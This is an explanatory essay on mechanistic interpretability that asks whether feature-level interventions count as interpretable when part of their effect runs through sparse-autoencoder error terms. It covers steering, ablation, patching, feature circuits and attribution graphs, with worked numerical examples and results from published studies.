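# Can an intervention be called interpretable when part of its effect flows through unexplained residuals?

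## How an activation is split into named features and an error term

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal computations. In much of this work, researchers also find something inside a model that seems to represent a concept, such as a bridge, a person's gender or a mistake in code, and change it to alter what the model does. They often call such a change interpretable because they can say in words what they changed. But the concepts they can name rarely account for everything inside the model at that point, and the remainder also affects the output. Can an intervention still be called interpretable when some of its effect passes through the part that nobody has explained?

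### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a series of long lists of numbers and uses the last one to predict the next token. Each of these lists is called an activation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. An activation with a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Most interpretability methods represent a concept as a direction in this space and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction.

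Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. Each layer takes in an activation, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The layers pass information to each other through this stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

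The word "residual" has two meanings here. The residual stream holds everything that the layers have added, including parts that researchers understand well. It is named after residual networks, an older design in which each layer computes a correction to add to its input. The unexplained residual is what remains of an activation after someone subtracts the part they can name. Calling this remainder the "error term" avoids confusion, since activations from the residual stream contain it too.

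### Sparse autoencoders and the error term

The most common tool for finding nameable directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and it works in two steps. An encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength aᵢ for every direction dᵢ in the dictionary: a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with zero in place of any negative result. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength, adds them all up and adds a constant list b, called the bias. The result is the reconstruction:

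x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ + b

A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. In the classic version, training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty drives most strengths to exactly zero, so a few active features describe each activation. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

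In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. People or another language model name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One feature responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. The team also compared features with individual neurons, which would be simpler to label. For 82% of the features they sampled from a smaller dictionary, no neuron in earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

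Sparsity has a cost. An SAE could copy the activation more accurately if it used more features, and its training gives up some accuracy to keep the list short. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write the activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the error term. The equation is exact, but only because ε is by definition x minus x̂. It holds for a terrible dictionary as well as for an excellent one, so being able to write it down is no evidence of having understood anything. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term. They did not think that they had found anywhere near all the features, and considered it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

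### An example with three numbers

Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (3, 1, 2), and the dictionary holds only the first two axes, with no bias. The reconstruction keeps the first two numbers and loses the third. Suppose also that the rest of the network computes a single output, x₁ + 2x₃.

| | Value | Squared length | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (3, 1, 2) | 14 | 7 |
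| Reconstruction x̂ | (3, 1, 0) | 10 | 3 |
| Error term ε | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The error term has 4/14 (29%) of the squared length but supplies 4 of the 7 units of output (57%). If the network instead computed x₁ + x₂, the error term would still have 29% of the squared length but would contribute nothing to the output.

The two percentages differ because squared length depends only on x and ε, while the contribution to the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to each direction. Training an SAE only to copy activations doesn't take that response into account, so the SAE can reconstruct a large component that the model hardly uses and miss a small one that the answer depends on.

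Researchers usually report the quality of an SAE as variance explained. The unexplained fraction is the average squared length of ε divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. In real models this number can mislead even as a description of the activations, leaving aside the model's outputs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is a few unusually large values, which tend to occur in the same few dimensions and token positions. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the others poorly. On Qwen-2.5-7B their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the total figure understated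 that error by a factor of about 890.

That is an extreme case, from small dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. In Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of SAEs, the corresponding factor was about 2.1. Delisle and Tan also report a measure that does involve the output, the splice cost, which is the rise in the model's prediction error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's own activation. Splice cost is closer to what matters here, but it is an average over ordinary text, so it can be low even when one particular answer depends mostly on the error term.

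### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers find out what a part of an activation does by changing that part while the model runs and watching the output. They can change it in three basic ways.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing an activation, usually by adding a direction to the activation. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into a reconstruction and an error term, fixed one feature at a chosen strength, left the error term unchanged and ran the later layers on the result. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

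Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a reference value, to see what depends on it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish zero ablation from mean ablation, which replaces the component with its average over a dataset. They consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. In the three-number example, zero ablation of the error term cuts the output from 7 to 3. If the third number averages 1.5 over many inputs, mean ablation cuts the output only to 6. Both results are correct, since the first measures how much the error term adds compared with nothing, and the second measures how much it adds compared with a typical input.

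Activation patching overwrites an activation with the one that the model computed on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", inserts them one at a time into the Colosseum run and looks for the ones that move the answer towards Paris. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the test passes over everything they share, such as the language and the kind of question. (Usage varies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, observes that some researchers also use "activation patching" for ablation and for changes closer to steering.)

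The error term can supply much of an output even when named features fully explain a change in that output. Suppose a second input produces the activation (5, 1, 2) and an output of 9. The error terms of the two runs are identical, so patching one run's error term into the other changes nothing, and the named first feature accounts for the whole difference of 2 between the outputs. The error term still supplies 4 of the 7 units in the original run. Calling an intervention interpretable is a claim about the change it causes, so its outside share must be small. The outside share is the fraction of the intervention's total effect that the error term or some other unnamed path carries.

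### Where unexplained material can enter

An intervention can include unexplained material in the edit itself, on the path from the edit to the output, or in a monitor's reading.

The error term can most obviously enter through the edit itself. A researcher who changes the strength of one dictionary feature at least starts with something named, but many steering directions do not come from a dictionary. A common method subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and the result may not be a sum of a few named features. Suppose a researcher adds (1, 0, 1) to the activation in the three-number example and describes this as raising the first feature. The output rises by 3, but the first feature accounts for only 1 of that.

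A clean edit can still have an unexplained effect later on. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching a component ordinarily affects all the components in later layers. Each of those layers computes something new from the changed activation, and an SAE trained there would split the result into its own features and error term. A later layer might take the first number, which has a name, and write twice its value along an axis that the later dictionary lacks. The change would then begin as a named feature and reach the output as part of an error term. Marks and colleagues therefore include error terms alongside features in their map of the computation, which keeps the unexplained part visible but does not explain it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, describes the same device under the name "error node". Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, which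 lets a change reach only one chosen later component and so helps distinguish direct routes from indirect ones.

The last place is the monitor, a program that checks a model's activations for problems or checks that a correction has worked. If it receives only the features, it can compute x̂ but has no information about ε. It therefore cannot distinguish the activations (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 20), which have the same reconstruction, (3, 1, 0), although their outputs are 7 and 43.

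### What a listener may conclude from the word "interpretably"

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. The researchers then read through the 67 features that mattered most to its decisions, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they retrained the classifier's final step on the same one-sided data, accuracy rose to 93.1% and agreement with gender fell to 52.0%.

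If researchers say they corrected this classifier "interpretably", a reader could take them to mean that it no longer relies on gender for biographies like these. The accuracy figures support this directly, even if every feature label is wrong. The retraining is further evidence because gender still predicted the training labels perfectly and the final step could use anything in the error terms. A strong, easily readable trace of gender there would probably have pushed the 52.0% back up.

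The listener could also take it to mean that the 55 labels describe what changed, so that a reader can predict which other judgements will shift and where the old habit might return. An auditor needs this stronger claim to decide whether the fix will hold on a different kind of document. High accuracy on a test set does not establish the claim. Whether it is true depends on how much of the correction's effect ran through the listed features, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that whatever their SAEs fail to capture remains uninterpretable.

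## What sparse autoencoders leave out, and how far circuits depend on it

An SAE may miss part of an activation because its dictionary is too small, in which case a larger dictionary should capture what is missing. But the missing part may also have a structure that no short list of directions can reproduce. The amount of error a larger dictionary could capture therefore limits how much bigger SAEs can reduce the share of an intervention's effect that flows through the error term.

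### What the error term contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tried to predict the error term ε from the activation x with a linear map, in which each output number is a fixed weighted sum of the input numbers. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

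The three-number example shows why this is informative. Its dictionary lacks the third axis, so the error term is always (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map reproduces exactly. If an SAE instead has all three axes but can use only one feature at a time, it keeps the largest number and drops the other two, so the error term contains x₃ on some inputs and not on others. A linear map applies the same weights to every input, so it cannot reproduce this switching.

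Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error term. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contains features that larger SAEs learn. With the number of active features held fixed, nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary size in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for total unexplained variance levels off at 18.6% for very large dictionaries, and nonlinear error makes up 12.2 percentage points of that. In some other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also fell when the SAE could use more features at once, but that makes the explanation longer.

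Further tests suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than linear error. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error. The features from the nonlinear part also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are small. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause of nonlinear error.

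Both the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error affect the model's output. In Gemma 2 9B, adding either part to the SAE's reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes the predictions worse, and if current trends continue, most of that error will remain in larger SAEs of the same kind.

### SAE errors against random errors of the same size

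Even if an error changes the output in proportion to its size, it could do more or less damage than other changes of that size. In a 2024 experiment that Engels and colleagues discuss, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with their SAE reconstructions. For comparison, he also tried random points as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were. He measured the effect as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

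Across two million tokens, the reconstructions of the residual stream changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs (attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens), the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The residual stream ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token, so errors that build up across a text can't fully explain the gap.

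One objection is that a random direction is too easy a standard. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any direction the model uses, so most of a random change has little effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of changing the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token's activation separately) can vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. A fairer comparison uses a random change that points along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that did this. In one of them, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the curve for ordinary SAE errors lies close to the curve for the improved baseline.

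This answers the claim that SAEs make unusually damaging errors, but it does not make the errors harmless. If the error ε has about the same effect as an equally large difference between two real activations, it probably contains the same kind of information as real activations, which is a reason to expect an intervention to have unexplained effects.

The same study also covers SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. Their errors tend to be large but hardly change the model's predictions, at least until the researchers scale them beyond a certain length.

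### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

All these measurements are averages over ordinary text. To find out how far a particular behaviour depends on the error term, researchers look at the behaviour's circuit, the part of the model's computation they think produces it. Marks and colleagues build circuits from SAE features and error terms, and measure the importance of both in the same way.

They start with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For any node a, meaning one feature or one error term at one token, they define the indirect effect as

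IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" stands for activation patching, which sets a to its value on the second input. A node has a large indirect effect if changing it from its singular to its plural value moves the prediction strongly towards "are". Running the model separately for every node would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the metric responds to tiny changes. They keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.

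An error node is much coarser than a feature. It stands for the entire error term at one place in the model and can contain any number of undiscovered features, but it counts as one node in the circuit's size.

To check a circuit C, the researchers set every node outside it to its average value and see how much of the behaviour remains. The score is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit running normally, m(M) is the average for the whole model and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4, the fully ablated model by 1 and the circuit by 2.5, then F = 1.5/3 = 0.5.

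Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement. About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. They evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit, since early nodes respond to particular words that the test sentences lack. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance collapsed, and even large circuits could no longer reach high scores. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This makes sense, because an attention or MLP output is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

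The named features were also necessary, since ablating a few of them destroyed the performance even when every error node stayed intact. Both results can be true because features and error terms often lie along the same path. If information passes through a feature, then an error term, then another feature, ablating any one of the three stops it. The losses from separate ablations can therefore add up to more than 100%, so an ablation that removes 90% of the performance doesn't mean that everything else contributes only 10%.

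The circuits that people read are much smaller than those with high faithfulness scores. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", the researchers chose circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Their diagrams include error nodes, which they couldn't interpret directly, so they labelled these nodes by their position in the circuit or left them outside the labelled groups.

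### Tracing the error terms in Gemma-2 2B

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of group research projects, investigated what the error nodes were doing. They used the same kind of sentence. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, Gemma-2 2B should predict a plural verb such as "go". The most important error nodes were in the residual stream at the last word.

They first found a problem with the faithfulness score, which they computed for each prompt and then averaged. On prompts where the model hardly preferred either verb, the denominator m(M) − m(∅) was close to zero, so the score could take almost any value. They therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the metric was above 4. The score of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the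 others.

The drop does not apply directly to the scores Marks and colleagues published, because their formula averages before dividing, which keeps a few prompts with tiny denominators from dominating. But any average can hide the fact that a circuit works on only half the inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that circuits chosen for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 can still be poor at reproducing the full model's wrong answers, and someone who wants to explain the model's mistakes would need those cases.

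The team then ablated the residual-stream error terms at the last word in all layers except the final two, replacing them with their averages. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, although every feature encoder was still running. Restoring about 25 chosen features in layers 18 and 19 to their strengths in the normal run raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. So most of what the error terms contributed had passed into named features by layer 19, but in the earlier layers information about the subject had travelled largely through the unexplained part of the activation.

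The experiment shows where the information becomes readable, but not what form it had before. At least three forms are possible, and with any of them, restoring the later features should repair the answer.

The simplest explanation is that the earlier SAEs lack some features that the later ones depend on. The team found this hard to believe, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss features used for something as common as verb agreement. It's more plausible if the missing features are weak. An SAE gains little reconstruction accuracy by using part of its dictionary for a short vector, even if later layers respond strongly to that vector, and this would be true at every layer.

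The team hypothesised that the model assembles a feature in pieces over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer detects it only when it is complete. In the circuit diagrams, error nodes in successive layers connect strongly to each other, as they would if they held parts of the same feature. The error terms in layers 11 to 18 seem to matter most, since ablating them alone reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. But restoring the performance took about 25 features, not the single "plural subject" feature in layer 18 that the team had predicted.

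The third possibility is that the error terms contain little information about the subject, and removing them may disrupt the later layers by producing activations unlike any in training. Another of the team's results suggests that this is not the full explanation. When they replaced error terms with those from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, the model moved towards the other verb. General damage would not favour one verb, so the error terms must carry some information about number. General damage could still account for part of the fall to 0.13, while self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation, would make the fall understate the error terms' contribution.

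Missing features and features spread over several layers both fit the evidence better than general damage does, but the experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations. Repeating the restoration with only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error would help. Larger dictionaries should help with missing features, but capturing a feature that the model builds up over several layers requires a dictionary that spans those layers.

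### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a dictionary of this second type, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a step in the computation instead of reconstructing an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

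The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with 30 million. Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement made the same top prediction as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers had picked prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also puts agreement at about 50%.

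A model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the missing error back at every layer and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The result matches the original exactly, but only because the error is defined as the difference between the two, as in x = x̂ + ε. The match holds only on that prompt because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.

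An attribution graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node adds to another, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't show what influences them, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues show which features influence an error term.

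On some prompts, researchers can trace the model's computation back only a short way. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal features had come from. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on unusual prompts like this one, which are also the prompts a safety researcher would most want explained.

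### What the graph scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues summarise the role of error nodes with two scores. The completeness score is the fraction of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with the receiving nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

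The scores differ because error can enter at every step on a path. If each node gets 80% of its input from named sources, completeness is 0.8 whatever the length of the paths, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for paths with two steps and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for paths with four.

On a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph's replacement score was 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder. Completeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, so there was almost as much error at each step as before, though a reader could easily conclude otherwise from the replacement scores alone.

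Most of the improvement probably came from shorter paths. On a different prompt, about countries and their capitals, paths averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If those lengths also held for the telephone prompt, the arithmetic above would give replacement scores of about 0.40 and 0.60, close to the reported ones. Switching to cross-layer transcoders also raised the average scores over a larger set of test prompts, more than any other change of method did, so the improvement isn't limited to this example.

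But shorter paths can leave out steps in the model's computation. In the per-layer graph for the capitals prompt, features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this process. If the original model works that way, the graph with the better score describes the mechanism less accurately.

Removing the less influential nodes to make a graph readable also lowers its scores, because the researchers count the removed nodes as error. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes had 0.58. The smallest graph therefore leaves much more unexplained than the transcoder's error alone.

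*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the 2025 figures, but the models and prompts were different, so the gain may not come from better methods.

Neither score measures an intervention's outside share, because both describe an existing output rather than a change in it. The researchers also ignore each arrow's sign when computing the scores, so two error nodes that push an answer in opposite directions count as two large influences even if they cancel out.

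### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and agreement between the two models' outputs can't show whether it also describes the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test will look equally faithful, even if one of them has parts with no counterpart in the original model.

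Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph. They multiply a feature's strength by some factor, often a negative one, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold those outputs fixed and let the original model compute the rest. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6 on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which fits a graph with separate paths for the sum's rough size and its final digit.

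Part of such a test is almost certain to succeed. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature follows from fixed weights, so the graph is very unlikely to be wrong about it. The real test is the effect on later features. If a graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically, but it may not weaken C.

Across 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influences the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted and actual effects were in the same order. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew quickly from layer to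 layer, especially in the size of the responses.

Error nodes are one likely reason for the growing gap. In the local replacement model they are constants, with the values they had before the intervention, so the graph has no way to represent an effect that begins in a named feature and continues through an error term. (The researchers themselves suspect the fixed normalisation factors as the reason for the differences in size.)

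They also found that setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Their explanation is that the features they chose captured only part of the mechanism. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single cross-layer feature had no effect at all for most features. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B made any difference on their own. The paper attributes this to redundancy. A feature can therefore take part in a computation even if removing it changes nothing, because something else, named or unnamed, does the same job.

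### Circuits without an error term

A more radical way to deal with the error term is to avoid learned dictionaries and use the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. Together, the neurons make up the MLP's computation exactly, so there is no error left over. Researchers had mostly given up on this approach because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and circuits of neurons seemed enormous. Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half of the performance on subject–verb agreement.

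In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made circuits on the same benchmark about 100 times smaller by using the units inside the MLP instead of its outputs to the residual stream, which earlier comparisons had used. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the performance. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes and the neuron circuits had none.

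Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and 200 neurons are useful as an explanation only if people can say what each one does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the inputs that activate them most strongly, but noticeably harder over the full range of inputs. Neurons also missed very specific concepts. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the phrase, while the best-matching neuron did so for almost none. A circuit of neurons has no error term, but its labels fit less well, so an intervention on a neuron may change things that its label doesn't cover.

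Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how well the two methods replace the original MLPs in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons at each step and added a small learned correction. Compared with transcoders, this version reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately but stayed closer to the original model's predictions. Improving its reconstruction did not improve its predictions. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs is therefore irrelevant to the model's behaviour, and a method with a smaller error term can still be less faithful to that behaviour.

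Similarly, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows that low reconstruction error does not ensure that a replaced layer works properly with the original layers around it. Its method replaces MLPs with sparse features to study how training for reasoning changes a model. Without one part of the training objective, the error in the internal activations stayed low, but the output diverged much more when only some of the layers were replaced.

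The division between named features and error may also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of the same size from different random starting points and compared their features. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 30% had a close match in the other dictionary, and in a dictionary of a million, only about 2% did. Most of the matching features corresponded to single neurons. If the other features depend on the random starting point, two teams that analyse the same model in the same way could name different parts of an activation and leave different parts in the error term.

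## Editing a feature while keeping or discarding the error term

Anyone who edits a feature must either keep or discard the error term, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. This choice can reverse the apparent effect of the edit.

### The two standard edits

Suppose a researcher wants to change the strength of one feature from aᵢ to a′ᵢ. If they keep the error term, the later layers receive

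x′ = x + (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ

This edit moves the activation along one named direction and leaves everything else as it was. If they discard the error term, they change the feature inside the reconstruction and pass that on instead:

x′ = x̂ + (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ = x + (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ − ε

The result is the first edit minus ε, so the model receives two interventions at once, a change to a named feature and the removal of everything the SAE did not capture.

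In the three-number example, the activation is (3, 1, 2), the dictionary lacks the third axis and the output is x₁ + 2x₃ = 7. Suppose the researcher raises the first feature from 3 to 5. With the error term kept, the activation becomes (5, 1, 2) and the output rises to 9. With the error term discarded, the activation becomes (5, 1, 0) and the output falls to 5. Someone who compared the second result with the original run would wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the output.

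The change in strength can also vary between inputs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses "feature steering" to mean holding a feature at a fixed strength, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Holding a feature at 5 raises it on an input where it was at 3 but lowers it on one where it was at 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this variation by adding the same amount on every input.

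### The reconstruction-only baseline

To separate the two interventions, researchers also run the model on the unedited reconstruction x̂. The change in output from the original run to this run is the effect of removing the error term, and the change from this run to the run on the edited reconstruction is the effect of changing the feature. In the example, x̂ gives an output of 3, so removing the error term lowers the output by 4 and changing the feature raises it by 2.

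Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Interpretability* how much this matters for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text description that fits it best. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the unmodified model was right 56.64% of the time. Replacing its final activation with an SAE reconstruction cut this to 36.33%, and strengthening the active features by half before reconstructing gave 39.49%. Strengthening the features therefore improved accuracy by 3 percentage points over reconstruction alone, although it seems to lower accuracy by 17 points when compared with the original model.

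A version that kept the error term reached 58.14%, better than the unmodified model. (It also used a different steering strength and restored the activation's original length, so its gain isn't directly comparable with the 3 points.)

Removing the error term doesn't always make predictions worse. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered a language model's prediction error by 0.20, while the reconstruction from an ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active features raised it by about 0.10. Because the baseline can shift in either direction, researchers have to measure it rather than assume a typical increase in error.

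The baseline is also limited because it measures the feature's effect in a model that has lost its error term. This makes no difference in the example, where the output is a sum, but it would if the output were x₁ × x₃. Raising the first feature with the error term in place would then raise the output from 6 to 10. Starting from the reconstruction, the same change would have no effect, because the third number would be zero in both runs. Someone who plans to steer the model with its error term intact needs to know about the rise of 4, but that rise depends entirely on an unnamed part of the activation.

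Researchers use both kinds of edit, depending on what they want to find out. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the error term when testing whether a set of features matters for a task, but uses the reconstruction-only baseline when comparing a single feature's effects across prompts.

### Encoding an edited activation again

After an edit, a researcher may run the SAE on the new activation x′ to check that the feature has the intended strength. But the encoder recomputes every feature's strength from x′, and whatever the new reconstruction misses becomes the new error term, which can include part of the edit.

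The earlier SAE, which can use only one feature at a time, leaves (0, 1, 2) in the error term when its input is (3, 1, 2). If a researcher adds 1.5 along the second axis, the input becomes (3, 2.5, 2). The first feature is still the strongest, so the reconstruction doesn't change and the whole edit ends up in the error term. If the researcher adds 3 instead, the second feature becomes the strongest and replaces the first. The first feature's 3 units then move into the error term, even though the researcher didn't change them.

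The encoder can also fail to detect a feature whose direction the decoder has learned correctly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a small artificial model whose true features are known, and points out that a dictionary direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. An edit along such a direction would be correct, but re-encoding the result wouldn't show it.

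An ordinary SAE also can't represent a feature that someone has pushed below zero, because its feature strengths are never negative. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that this can make the wrong feature appear. In Gemma 2 2B, their steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, reduced one feature. The encoder represented that reduction as an increase in another feature, which pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82) and was rarely active on the prompts used to make the vector.

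When Mayne and colleagues encoded the steering vector by itself, the encoder's constants dominated the result because the vector was much shorter than a normal activation. The most active features were almost the same as for a vector of zeros. This problem should be smaller for an edited activation, which still contains the original one. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations with and without the concept separately and subtracting the feature strengths. This allows negative differences, but it brings in the errors of two reconstructions.

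### Why correlation does not determine an edit's effect

The first formula specifies the edit exactly, but not how later layers respond to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that changing a feature whose activity correlates with a behaviour does not necessarily change the behaviour. Researchers often choose features by this correlation and expect the edit to change the behaviour.

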